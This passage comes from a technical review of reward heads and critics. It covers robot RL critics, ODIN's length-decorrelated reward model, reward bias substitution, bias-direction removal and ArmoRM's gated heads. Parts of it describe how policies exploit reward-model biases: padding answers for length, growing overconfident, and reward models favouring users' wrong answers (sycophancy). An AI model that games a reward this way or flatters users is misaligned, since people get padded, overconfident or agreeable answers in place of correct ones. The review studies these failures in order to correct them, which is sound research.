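Normalisation alone could explain much of this. Suppose two steps have energy advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, which normalise to −1 and +1. If the energy reward grows tenfold, the advantages become −5 and +5, which also normalise to −1 and +1, so the increase doesn't affect the policy. A single critic, by contrast, produces only one combined advantage, in which the larger rewards dominate.

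Scale robustness may not require separate networks. In *APEX*, Sood, Nakhwa and colleagues (2025) trained legged robots using one critic with two outputs, one for movement style and one for the task. They normalised each output's advantages and reported stable training when reward scales changed by a factor of up to 30. Their method also guides early exploration with recorded motions, which may contribute to the stability.

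If collisions form their own group, doubling the collision reward has no effect on the policy update, because normalising removes the factor of two. A designer who wants to reweight the heads has to apply the weights after normalising, as Sood and colleagues do.

Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues trained their robot only on a slow walk, but it trotted in simulation when they commanded a trot. They credit the separate foot-contact critic, which they think led to a more general representation of gait. This is the closest they come to a claim about what a critic encodes. But the policy receives the desired foot heights as an input, which could be enough to explain the trot, and they did not run the same test on a single-critic policy. The trot is also evidence about the policy, not about the critic's predictions.

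Separate networks avoid the compromise that a narrow trunk forces on its heads, but all three critics still learn from the same states in the same runs. If the body usually tilts when the arm reaches far, the locomotion critic can use the arm's position as a stand-in for tilt.

These methods also cannot separate concerns that a single reward term mixes. In the published reward table, the arm's terms for action smoothness, torque and joint speed use the symbols for the legs. This is probably a notation error, but if the code did the same, an accurate manipulation critic would partly predict how the legs move.

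### One critic or two on a humanoid

*Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) compared two training runs on a simulated humanoid robot that reaches for targets while standing or walking. One run used a single critic, which predicted the combined value of walking and reaching from 109 inputs. The other used a leg critic with 57 inputs and an arm critic with 52, each trained on its own rewards. The arm critic's inputs still included the motion of the body and the state of the legs, so it could use information about walking.

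The original evaluation held the robot's fingers open in both cases. In the single-critic run, however, the policy had controlled the fingers for 94% of training, so Yardımcı evaluated it again with the fingers free. In the table, a reach counts only if the hand gets close enough to the target, has moved far enough and arrives in time.

| | Single critic, fingers held open | Single critic, fingers free | Two critics |
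|---|---|---|---|
| Standing: successful reaches | 53.8% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Standing: steps to target | 22.6 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Standing: successes per 1,000 steps | 7.0 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| Walking: successful reaches | 51.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Walking: steps to target | 16.4 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Walking: successes per 1,000 steps | 7.7 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

Freeing the fingers reduced the two-critic policy's speed advantage while standing from 3.5 times as fast to 1.3 times as fast, and made the success rates while walking almost equal.

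Yardımcı acknowledges that even the remaining difference may not come from the critics. The single-critic run finished training on reaching while standing still, whereas the two-critic run finished on reaching while walking at up to 0.6 metres per second. The reward weights also differed, each design was trained only once, and the evaluation replaced the single-critic run's leg controller with the one from the two-critic run.

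The runs also used different update rules. The single-critic run updated the arm and leg policies from one summed advantage, while the two-critic run gave each policy its own. This matters for reward heads because a designer could compute separate advantages from two outputs on a shared trunk, so separate networks were unnecessary if the separate advantages produced the gain.

Yardımcı also considered a mechanism that resembles cross-talk, in which a single critic lets the walking reward suppress arm movement, but the measured arm actions don't support it. The single-critic policy commanded smaller arm actions, averaging 2.43 against 3.35. With its fingers free, the average fell further, to 2.14, yet its reaching improved. These figures also describe the policies' commands rather than the critics.

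Separate critics may still improve control. Yardımcı cites another humanoid system, CWI, in which replacing three critics with one increased the hand's tracking error in simulation. Comparisons of this kind can't test for leakage, because a single critic that predicts the total has no named heads for meaning to leak between. The relevant baseline is a shared trunk with one named head per concern, trained on the same labels as the separate networks.

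### Blocking one output's gradient

Separate networks take more memory and computation than shared layers with one output's gradient blocked. Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, tested both approaches on simulated robots. Their agents use transformers to process recent observations. The actor and the critic either had a transformer each or shared one. In the shared versions, either both the actor's and the critic's gradients updated the transformer, or only the actor's did.

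The paper's numbered list of these designs appears to swap two labels. It describes "shared without freezing" as the version that blocks the critic's gradient, but the captions and discussion use "freezing" to mean blocking that gradient. The explanation of the results depends on "freezing" having this meaning.

Blocking the critic's gradient worked about as well as giving the actor and critic separate transformers. When both trained a shared transformer, performance collapsed, and on one simulated robot the gradients became extremely large. Sharing a layer caused similar instability in simpler networks without transformers.

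The collapse itself probably doesn't carry over to reward heads. Training moves the actor towards actions with a higher estimated value while the critic corrects that estimate, so each keeps changing the other's objective. Reward heads trained on recorded labels all reduce squared errors against fixed targets. Their gradients can conflict, which CAGrad addresses, but small enough steps still reduce the summed error, which can't fall below zero. Value heads are less safe because their targets include their own estimates.

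A head can work with features it did not help to train. The policy trained with the blocked critic was about as strong as the one with separate transformers. The transformer had 128 features per time step, so it may have had ample capacity for information that the actor didn't need. A narrow trunk lacks that spare capacity, which is why gradient stopping in the two-head example left the collision head with only information about energy use.

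Kachaev and colleagues plotted some of their transformers' internal features as clusters to compare ways of feeding in observations, actions and rewards. For the shared and separate designs, they measured return and gradient size, so the study doesn't establish whether the blocked critic's forecasts relied on the wrong features.

*ADAPT* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) blocks gradients in the same way in a robot that navigates dark factories by sound and depth. A large multimodal model chooses the moves, and a value head reads the model's final features without sending gradients back. The stated reason is to avoid a second copy of the large model, not to prevent semantic leakage. The robot reached its target in 90.6% of trials in unfamiliar factories without background noise, but this result is for the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of blocking gradients.

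ADAPT also gives its value head the share of the episode's time that remains. The same approach is useful for reward heads, because a blocked head can't train the trunk to supply missing information, so the designer has to supply it directly. In the two-head example, if the blocked collision head also received a reading of collision risk with a noise variance of 0.25, its cross-talk would fall from 0.8 to 0.33 and its R² would rise from 0.64 to 0.85. An exact reading would remove the cross-talk.

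Designs differ in which heads' gradients they block. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) lets the value heads train the shared perception layers but blocks the policy heads' gradients from reaching them. A designer could also block the gradients from every reward head and train the trunk on something else, such as predicting the next observation. No reward head would then shape the features that the others use. But those features could still mix factors that are correlated in the data, as Träuble and colleagues found for features learned without labels.

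### Isolated heads with no higher score

Only one of these experiments measured how much heads interfere with each other. Cilan, Muhacıroğlu and Bekar (2026), in *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces*, built an agent that chooses a type of action and then the numbers that specify it. In a simulated football task, for example, a kick needs a target on the pitch and a shot needs a position on the goal line. The heads that output these numbers either had a separate small network for each type of action or shared a trunk. These are action heads rather than reward heads, but the same question about sharing applies to both.

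To measure interference, the researchers applied a training step meant for one head and recorded how all the outputs changed:

interference ratio = (change in the other heads' outputs) / (change in the head's own output).

Isolated heads score zero for leakage by construction, while the shared heads stayed clearly above zero on the football tasks. The table gives success rates averaged over the middle half of five runs. The widened trunk has as many weights as all the isolated heads combined.

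| Task | Isolated heads | Shared trunk | Shared trunk, widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Football, harder version | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Steering with four actuators | 0.91 | 0.93 | not tested |

The isolated heads had a small lead in the basic football task, but it disappeared once the shared trunk was widened to the same size. The uncertainty is considerable because each design had five runs, and the interval for the widened trunk in that task is 0.62 to 0.83. Cilan and colleagues credit none of their results to isolation. They suggest that their method tolerates the disturbance because it trains the heads for many types of action at every step, including types the agent did not choose.

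Interference comes from a training step, whereas cross-talk comes from a change in the world. Either can occur without the other. For example, the noisy-meter case has cross-talk but no interference because its encoders share no weights.

In the reverse case, a shared trunk computes x1 and x1 + x2. The energy head reads the first feature, and the collision head subtracts the first from the second. Both heads are exact, so there is no cross-talk. But a training step that changes the first feature to correct the energy head also changes the collision head's output.

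Reducing interference is a sound reason to use orthogonal head weights, even though they don't prevent leakage. In a linear trunk, a step made for one head changes another head's output in proportion to the dot product of their weights. When the weights are orthogonal, this product is zero and the other head's output doesn't change.

The measured interference was not clearly visible in the success rate, and leakage between reward heads could go unnoticed in the same way.

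### Separate memories for reward and punishment

Isolating heads and blocking gradients do not change the training states. Wang and Uchibe changed the data each value function learns from. Their agent has one value function for reward and another for punishment, and each trains on samples from its own replay buffer, a store of past steps.

They split the total reward by its sign, so a positive total counts as reward and a negative total as punishment. In their grid mazes, reaching the goal adds 1 and hitting an obstacle subtracts 0.1, and the two seldom happen together. The rule would work badly for the hospital robot. If a step gained 1 for progress and lost 0.4 for passing too close to a visitor, the reward part would be 0.6 and the punishment part zero, so the collision penalty would already be in the wrong component before training began.

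The sorting of steps into buffers doesn't use the sign of the reward. It compares how likely two policies are to choose the action taken, one that seeks punishment and one that seeks the goal:

D = (probability under the punishment-seeking policy) / (sum of both probabilities).

Steps with a high D go to the punishment buffer, and the rest go to the reward buffer. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, D is 0.75, and the step counts as punishment-seeking. A collision on a shortcut to the goal might have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, giving a D of 0.25. It would go to the reward buffer, and the punishment function would not learn from it.

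Wang and Uchibe compared no replay buffer, a single buffer and separate buffers in a grid maze with three rooms. Separate buffers led to faster learning, shorter paths and fewer collisions. The benefit was greatest when their method tied the two policies most closely. They also tested simulated wheeled robots, but every method with separate reward and punishment functions used separate buffers in those tests, so the evidence for splitting comes from the maze.

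Wang and Uchibe also mapped the learned values across the maze. Splitting the replay buffer in two left the reward values nearly the same but made the punishment values much more structured. These maps are better evidence than returns of what the value functions mean, but a structured map can still be wrong. Wang and Uchibe could have checked the maps, since elsewhere in the paper they calculate value functions directly from a maze's rules.

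Any such check would have to keep the policies fixed, because their method deliberately makes each value function depend on the other's policy.

Whether splitting the data reduces leakage depends on how you split it. Suppose the hospital robot has recorded 100 trips. Energy use and collision risk were both high on 45 trips and both low on another 45. Only energy use was high on 5 trips, and only collision risk was high on the other 5. The correlation between the two is 0.8, as in the two-head example.

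If the 50 high-risk trips go to the collision head's buffer and the rest to the energy head's, collision risk never varies in the energy buffer. The energy head then has no data to teach it that risk is irrelevant, so its output in a crowded corridor is unreliable. A better scheme gives both heads equal numbers of samples from the four kinds of trip. This reduces the correlation to zero, along with the energy head's cross-talk in the noisy-meter case. But training would sample each rare trip nine times as often as each common one, so a few bad labels on rare trips could do a lot of harm.

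Similar quotas already work for other purposes. Cilan and colleagues drew a quarter of each training batch from stretches of experience that contained a success. In the basic football task, this raised the success rate of a stripped-down agent from 0.24 to 0.67.

### From better returns to cleaner meanings

Returns are especially weak evidence about critics trained with PPO. PPO uses a critic mainly as a baseline to subtract from the rewards that followed an action. Suppose two actions in the same state lead to total energy penalties of −4 and −2. A critic that forecasts −3 gives them advantages of −1 and +1. A leaking critic that forecasts −5 gives them +1 and +3, but the second action is still 2 points better. Sood and colleagues use the standard result that a baseline that depends only on the state doesn't change the average policy update. It can still make the update noisier. The result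 is only approximate in practice, because PPO usually also uses the critic to estimate later rewards, but it explains how a robot could learn well from critics whose names are wrong.

A direct test would use one finished policy and one set of recorded runs. An engineer would train value heads on the same labels in three designs: a shared trunk, a trunk with some gradients blocked, and separate networks. Each design would have the same number of weights and be trained several times. Since the policy is the same throughout, differences between the heads can't come from differences in behaviour.

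The engineer would then set up pairs of simulator states that differ in one respect, such as a trolley beside the hospital robot's path or a heavier load. From each state, the robot would follow the policy many times, and the engineer would average the discounted sum of each reward component. Let ΔG_1 and ΔG_2 be the differences in these averages for energy and collisions, and ΔV_1 the difference in the energy head's forecast. Over many pairs, the engineer would fit

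ΔV_1 = a ΔG_1 + b ΔG_2.

An accurate energy head has a = 1 and b = 0, where b is its cross-talk. Fitting both terms is useful because few changes to a scene affect only one concern. For example, adding a trolley may make the robot brake and also increase the risk of a collision.

If the two true differences are correlated across the chosen pairs, noise in the measurements can look like cross-talk. Suppose both true differences have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and chance variation between runs adds a variance of 0.25 to the measured ΔG_1. A perfect energy head would then appear to have a cross-talk of 0.33, for the same reason that a noisy meter produces real leakage. Using 25 times as many runs would reduce this false reading to 0.02, and choosing pairs whose true differences are uncorrelated would remove it.

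Yardımcı has prepared a comparison in which only the critic changes, with at least three runs of each design. Adding a critic with two named heads on one trunk would let the comparison test leakage as well as control. Once the critics are trained, measuring their cross-talk requires simulator time but no further training.

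## ODIN, a reward model with one head for quality and one for length

A simulator can record collisions and energy use separately, but nobody can record the quality of a written answer in the same way, so language model developers mostly have to rely on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. *ODIN* splits these preferences between two reward heads on a shared trunk. One head tracks the answer's length, which is easy to count, and the other is meant to capture whatever else people valued.

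### How length gets into the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with a linear head that outputs a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Each training example pairs the answer that a person chose, y_w, with the one they rejected, y_l. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

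P(y_w chosen) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give P = 50%, and a lead of 1 gives P = 73%. Training minimises −log P. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, the language model that will answer users, to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to all of a reward model's scores for a given prompt does not change the loss.

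Reward models learn to favor length because people tend to choose longer answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the winning answers are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (words or pieces of words). In ODIN's test data, 66% of the winning answers are longer, and an ordinary reward model reached 70.1% accuracy, only four points more than counting tokens would. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the scores rose strongly with length.

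We can't always tell from preferences alone whether people valued length or something that comes with it. Liu and colleagues prove this for the extreme case in which quality and length are perfectly correlated. A reward model can then shift weight between the two without changing any predicted choice. Length can be a sign of quality, since a longer answer may cover more of what the user asked. But a policy can add words more easily than substance, so even a modest reward for length can produce padding.

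### Two heads and three losses

ODIN adds a quality head, r_Q, and a length head, r_L, to the trunk. The ranking loss is the usual one, applied to their sum:

L_rank = −log σ([r_Q(x, y_w) + r_L(x, y_w)] − [r_Q(x, y_l) + r_L(x, y_l)]).

As in any network trained only on the total, this loss leaves the split between the heads open. The correlation loss is there to settle it:

L_len = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length).

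Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's output is uncorrelated with length and the length head's output rises linearly with length. The length head's output then depends only on length, so any other information that predicts people's choices must come from the quality head.

The orthogonality loss is the absolute dot product of the two heads' weight vectors:

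L_orth = |w_Q · w_L|.

Orthogonal weights alone don't make the heads' outputs uncorrelated, so ODIN combines them with a correlation loss. This loss also affects the trunk, so training is supposed to place length and quality along separate directions.

Both penalties on the quality head have a trivial solution. If w_Q shrinks to zero, the head gives every answer the same score, and the length head does all the ranking. ODIN guards against this with weight normalisation, which controls the size of a weight vector separately from its direction. The full loss is

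L_rank + λ_L [L_len(chosen answers) + L_len(rejected answers)] + λ_O L_orth,

with both λ set to 1.

Once the reward model is trained, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone. This amounts to reweighting the heads with a weight of zero on length. The reward therefore loses any quality information that leaked into the length head and keeps any length information that leaked into the quality head.

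### What each penalty contributed

*ODIN* used training data from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. It took every pair of ranked English answers to the same prompt, for a total of 22,065 examples. The trunk was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and training updated all its weights over three passes through the data.

The table compares an ordinary one-head reward model with ODIN's quality head. The last two columns split the test pairs by which answer people preferred.

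| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, correlation loss only | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN, both losses | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation loss alone brought the correlation between score and length from 0.451 to about zero with no loss of accuracy. Adding the orthogonality loss moved it by another 0.02 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Two rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores with the order of the lengths, had fallen to −0.04 and −0.05 with the correlation loss alone, and the orthogonality loss brought both to within 0.01 of zero.

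Differences this small may be due to chance, since each row reports only the model with the highest validation accuracy and gives no spread between training runs. The table also has no row for the orthogonality loss alone. Better evidence for that loss comes from the next stage of training, where *ODIN* reports that policies trained with both losses did better than policies trained with only the correlation loss. That makes the orthogonality loss a useful addition, but doesn't establish that length and quality ended up in separate features.

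### When people preferred the shorter answer

The quality head's accuracy suggests that it still depends on length, even though its correlation with length is only −0.03. When people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head scored that answer higher only 45.4% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Its accuracy was higher on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and the penalties reduced this gap by about a fifth, from 47.5 points to 37.

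The same figures give the share of pairs in which the quality head scores the longer answer higher. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so the share is

0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × (100% − 45.4%) = 73%.

For the ordinary reward model it is 78%. By this measure, the penalties closed less than half of the distance to people's own 66%.

An ideal quality head would still use some features that go with length, because longer answers are sometimes better. Even a head that exceeds 66% isn't necessarily faulty. When it can't distinguish two answers by their content, the longer one is the better guess, just as a robot with a noisy energy meter can improve its energy estimate by using collision risk. Some of the people who preferred the shorter answer may also have chosen badly. But a head that used neither length nor anything associated with it would not be expected to fall below 50%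 on these pairs, so the quality head is evidently still using one or the other.

### A correlation across prompts and a ranking within them

The two results are compatible if the ranking loss and the correlation loss compare different sets of answers. The ranking loss compares two answers to the same prompt. The correlation loss, as written, is computed over a batch of many prompts, separately for the chosen and the rejected answers, so each correlation mostly compares answers to different prompts. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and *ODIN* does not test it.

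Suppose a batch contains three prompts, and the quality head gives these scores:

| Prompt | Shorter answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| A quick fact | 90 tokens, score 1 | 110 tokens, score 2 |
| An explanation | 290 tokens, score 2 | 310 tokens, score 3 |
| An essay | 490 tokens, score 1 | 510 tokens, score 2 |

The head scores the longer answer higher every time. Yet the longer answers score 2, 3 and 2, so the correlation between their scores and lengths is exactly zero, and it is also zero among the shorter answers. Over all six answers, the correlation is 0.04.

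A trained network could do this fairly easily. Let T(x) be the typical length of an answer to prompt x, which the trunk can estimate from the prompt, and let q be the true quality. Suppose the ranking loss favours a total of q + a × length. The heads can divide it like this:

r_Q = q + c (length − T(x))

r_L = (a − c) × length.

The two heads' outputs sum to q + a × length − c T(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the ranking loss for any c. When c is above zero, the quality head rewards an answer for being longer than usual for its prompt. This barely raises the correlation loss if lengths vary much more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt.

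Computing the correlation between the difference in quality scores and the difference in length for each pair, with the two responses in random order, would close the gap because T(x) would cancel. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, since part of the relationship between quality and length is real.

The problem occurs in practice with a related method. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published correction on five reward models, each scoring 64 answers per prompt. The correction fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt figure rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics problems, the within-prompt figure rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

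After the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on the mathematics problems. This experiment supports the general point about pooling, but the correction works differently from ODIN, whose within-prompt correlation has not yet been measured.

### Policies trained on the quality head

A policy chooses among answers to one prompt, so within-prompt bias is the kind it can exploit. *ODIN* trained policies from Vicuna-7B with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler method that needs no value network. GPT-4 compared their answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the paper compares methods by the best score each achieved at a given average length.

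For responses above 210 tokens, policies trained on ODIN's quality head always did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even though training for the ordinary policies also included length penalties and limits on extreme scores. Eight students compared answers from policies of similar average length and also preferred ODIN's. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ODIN's policies scored about 34.6, against 33.7 to 33.9 for the ordinary policies and 32.7 for the starting model. Scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed.

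These are better tests than the correlation because they hold length roughly constant, but they don't show that ODIN stopped rewarding length. One of ODIN's selected policies averaged 260 tokens, compared with 220 for the starting model. Either good answers needed the extra words or the quality head still scored longer answers higher.

Attempts to reproduce the benefit have been less successful. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compared a policy trained with ODIN against one trained with an ordinary reward model, using different preference data. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the judge preferred ODIN's answers in 28% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 31%. But ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy's, so a judge that favours longer answers may have penalised them. In another replication, ODIN's policy scored below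 its starting model, which suggests that training failed.

Bu and colleagues propose keeping the length head and weighting it according to the prompt, so that length can earn credit in an essay but not in an answer to a quick factual question. In their comparison, the judge preferred this method's answers 37% of the time and the ordinary policy's 28% of the time, and the method's answers were still shorter, at 228 tokens. If length is part of quality for some prompts, discarding the length head removes something people wanted.

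### When another bias takes over

Even a perfect correction for length can make a policy worse in another respect. In what Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, optimisation shifts towards another feature correlated with the bias that developers removed from the reward.

A two-feature case shows how this works. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1 to length and 0.5 to sounding confident, both measured in standard deviations, and that neither improves the answer. In the starting policy's answers, the two have a correlation of −0.5, because shorter answers contain fewer hedges. If the features are normally distributed and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has strength 1, training shifts the average confidence by

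0.5 + (−0.5 × 1) = 0.

The reward for confidence pushes confidence up, and the reward for length pushes it down by the same amount. Removing the weight on length eliminates this downward bias, so confidence rises by 0.5 even though the reward for confidence is unchanged.

When the correlation in the starting policy is +0.5, the same correction has the opposite effect and reduces the rise in confidence from 1 to 0.5. The reward model is the same in both cases, so its scores on a fixed test set are identical. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the test data and the reward models the same and varies only the starting policy.

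The theorem shows that such cases exist, but test scores can still be useful. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the rank correlation between ten reward models' test accuracy and the results of optimising against them was 0.61 to 0.75. To rule out substitution, a developer has to compare answers from policies optimised before and after the correction, measuring their quality and any other features that might have shifted. The developer can still miss shifts in features they didn't think to measure.

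As an example, Lamparth and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each of three settings. The last row gives the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
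| Accuracy, open-ended trivia | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered it a success. But trivia accuracy fell by 15 points and the model became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence near their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

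The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the damage. Stated confidence rose by only four points, and the experiment didn't measure how strongly the reward model favoured confident answers from these policies. The experiment also used only one reward model and one starting policy. It still shows that correcting for length can harm something that length statistics don't measure.

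Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They classify ODIN as "not certified" because, although it reports gains at matched length, it doesn't track features such as confidence or flattery in the trained policies and tests only one starting model. This classification doesn't show that ODIN's policies became overconfident.

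### Removing a direction from the features

Developers can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in the trunk's final features that corresponds to a bias, and delete it. For length, they took correct solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model write longer versions, which raised the average from 171 words to 477. They then subtracted the average features of the concise solutions from those of the verbose ones and scaled the result to length 1. With p for this direction and h for the features of a new answer, the reward head reads

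h − (p · h) p.

For a linear head with weights w, this is the same as keeping h and replacing w with w − (w · p) p, which is orthogonal to p. The method therefore resembles ODIN's orthogonality loss, but it has two advantages. The trunk is frozen, so training can't rearrange the features to evade the constraint. Also, p comes from answers to the same questions with correctness held fixed, so it captures length differences within a prompt. With p removed, a linear head gives the verbose and concise solutions used to find p exactly the same average score, though scores within individual pairs can still differ.

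The correction mostly worked well on new prompts. Across the five reward models, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on the mathematics problems. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers on AlpacaEval, the correction improved the choices of four models but made the fifth's worse.

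The original bias also differed between models. An older reward model favoured verbose solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalised verbose solutions and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. A fixed length penalty would have made these newer models worse, whereas deleting the direction reduced the bias in both cases.

Fein and colleagues had similar success in correcting the reward models' bias against hedging. Before the correction, adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the direction for hedging made them less likely to choose a confident wrong answer over the hedged correct one. The method also reduced bias towards answers in certain positions in a list, but only in three of the models.

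Stated confidence was harder to handle because it sometimes carries real information. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether the reward models' preference for higher confidence correlated with their ability to judge the questions correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing only half of each direction left the second model's correlation unchanged.

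The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could judge correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Deleting a direction for agreement reduced this, but either made the models less likely to favour the user's answer when it was right or had other drawbacks.

A linear correction can't avoid that trade-off when the two signals overlap. Suppose that agreement and correctness correspond to directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.6. A head that uses only the correctness direction gives a correct answer 1 point. After the correction removes the agreement direction from the head, the same answer gets 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 points, even though the head originally had no bias towards agreement.

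## ArmoRM and the features that language reward models share

ODIN separates length from everything else people value in an answer. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024, gives a language reward model 19 named heads. Its developers blocked every head's gradient from reaching the trunk, so it is a test of gradient stopping on a trunk with thousands of features.

### Nineteen heads on a frozen trunk

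ArmoRM's trunk is Llama-3 8B, an open language model that had already been trained as an ordinary reward model with a single score. Wang and colleagues ran rated answers through it and saved the features at each answer's last token. They then used linear regression to fit heads that predict the ratings from those features, leaving the trunk unchanged.

The ratings came from eight data sets. Five heads predict human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from the HelpSteer data set. Another five predict ratings that GPT-4 gave in UltraFeedback, including honesty, truthfulness and a second helpfulness score. One head predicts whether an answer is safe, five rate code, and three give overall scores. The developers used separate heads for similar qualities when the raters and their instructions differed.

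Each answer has ratings only from its own data set, and the loss skips the missing ones:

loss = Σ_i Σ_n (w_i · h_n − r_in)².

Here h_n is the fixed feature vector of answer n, r_in is its rating for concern i, and the inner sum covers only answers that have this rating. Each weight vector w_i appears in only one term of the outer sum, so training amounts to 19 separate regressions, and one head's labels cannot affect another head.

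Freezing the trunk stops the gradients from every head before they reach it. This keeps the heads from interfering with each other during training, but their scores still rose and fell together. Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores correlated highly with verbosity.

This is not very surprising, because a regression uses any feature that helps predict its rating, just as the energy head with the noisy meter used collision risk. Training each head on its own data set may make this worse. The safety head learned only from the BeaverTails data set, so its training did not penalize it for responding to other qualities that happened to accompany safe answers in that data. The code heads learned only from answers about code, so their scores for a poem are extrapolations.

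### A gate that sees only the prompt

A small network, the gate, combines the heads. It reads the trunk's features for the prompt x and outputs 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1:

R = g_1(x) r_1′ + ... + g_19(x) r_19′.

The gate can give safety more weight when the user requests something dangerous than when the user poses a mathematics problem. It was trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the trunk and heads stayed fixed.

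The r′ in the formula are corrected scores. Since the gate's weights can't be negative, the gate can't cancel a bias towards verbosity that most heads have. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's score:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbosity,

and chose λ_i so that the rank correlation between r_i′ and the verbosity score was zero on UltraFeedback.

Subtracting the verbosity score removes verbosity but little else that the heads share. Suppose the helpfulness and correctness scores correlate at 0.94 with each other and at 0.6 with verbosity. After the subtraction, their correlation is still (0.94 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.91. The subtraction can also carry errors into other heads, because the verbosity score is itself the output of a learned head. If that score rises by 0.3 for each unit of complexity, the subtraction lowers the score of a head with λ = 0.6 by 0.18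 per unit.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The single-score model that supplied its trunk scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. These results are good evidence for the combined score but give almost no evidence that each head measures what its name describes. If two heads give nearly the same score to every answer, the gate can move weight from one to the other while barely changing R.

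The gate's weights are also a poor guide to why one answer beat another. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Beyond Routing Weights* about reward models that send each prompt to a few specialised experts. The weights show which prompts an expert receives, but not how it judges the answers. The paper proposes interpreting an expert through the answer pairs for which its contribution differs most. In ArmoRM, the matching quantity would be the gate's weight for a head times the difference between that head's two scores. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness 0.2, and the safety scores differ by 0.01 and the helpfulness scores by 0.2, then safety contributes 0.006 to the preference. Helpfulness contributes 0.04, which is far more, despite having a third of the weight.

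### How strongly accurate heads should correlate

The correlation between two heads means little unless we also know how strongly the attributes they predict are correlated. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on each of the five attributes. Helpfulness correlated at 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity.

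The other four attributes together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 0.8525² = 72.7%, so the remaining three added almost nothing. Helpfulness ratings in this data mostly track correctness, so an accurate helpfulness head's scores must too.

Accurate heads might even correlate more strongly than the ratings do. Suppose true helpfulness and true correctness correlate at 0.95, and independent random error makes up 10% of the variance in each rating. The ratings then correlate at 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, close to the observed figure. A regression on many answers averages out much of this error, so two heads without leakage would correlate at close to 0.95. A higher correlation between heads than between ratings is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than it would be if the ratings had no error.

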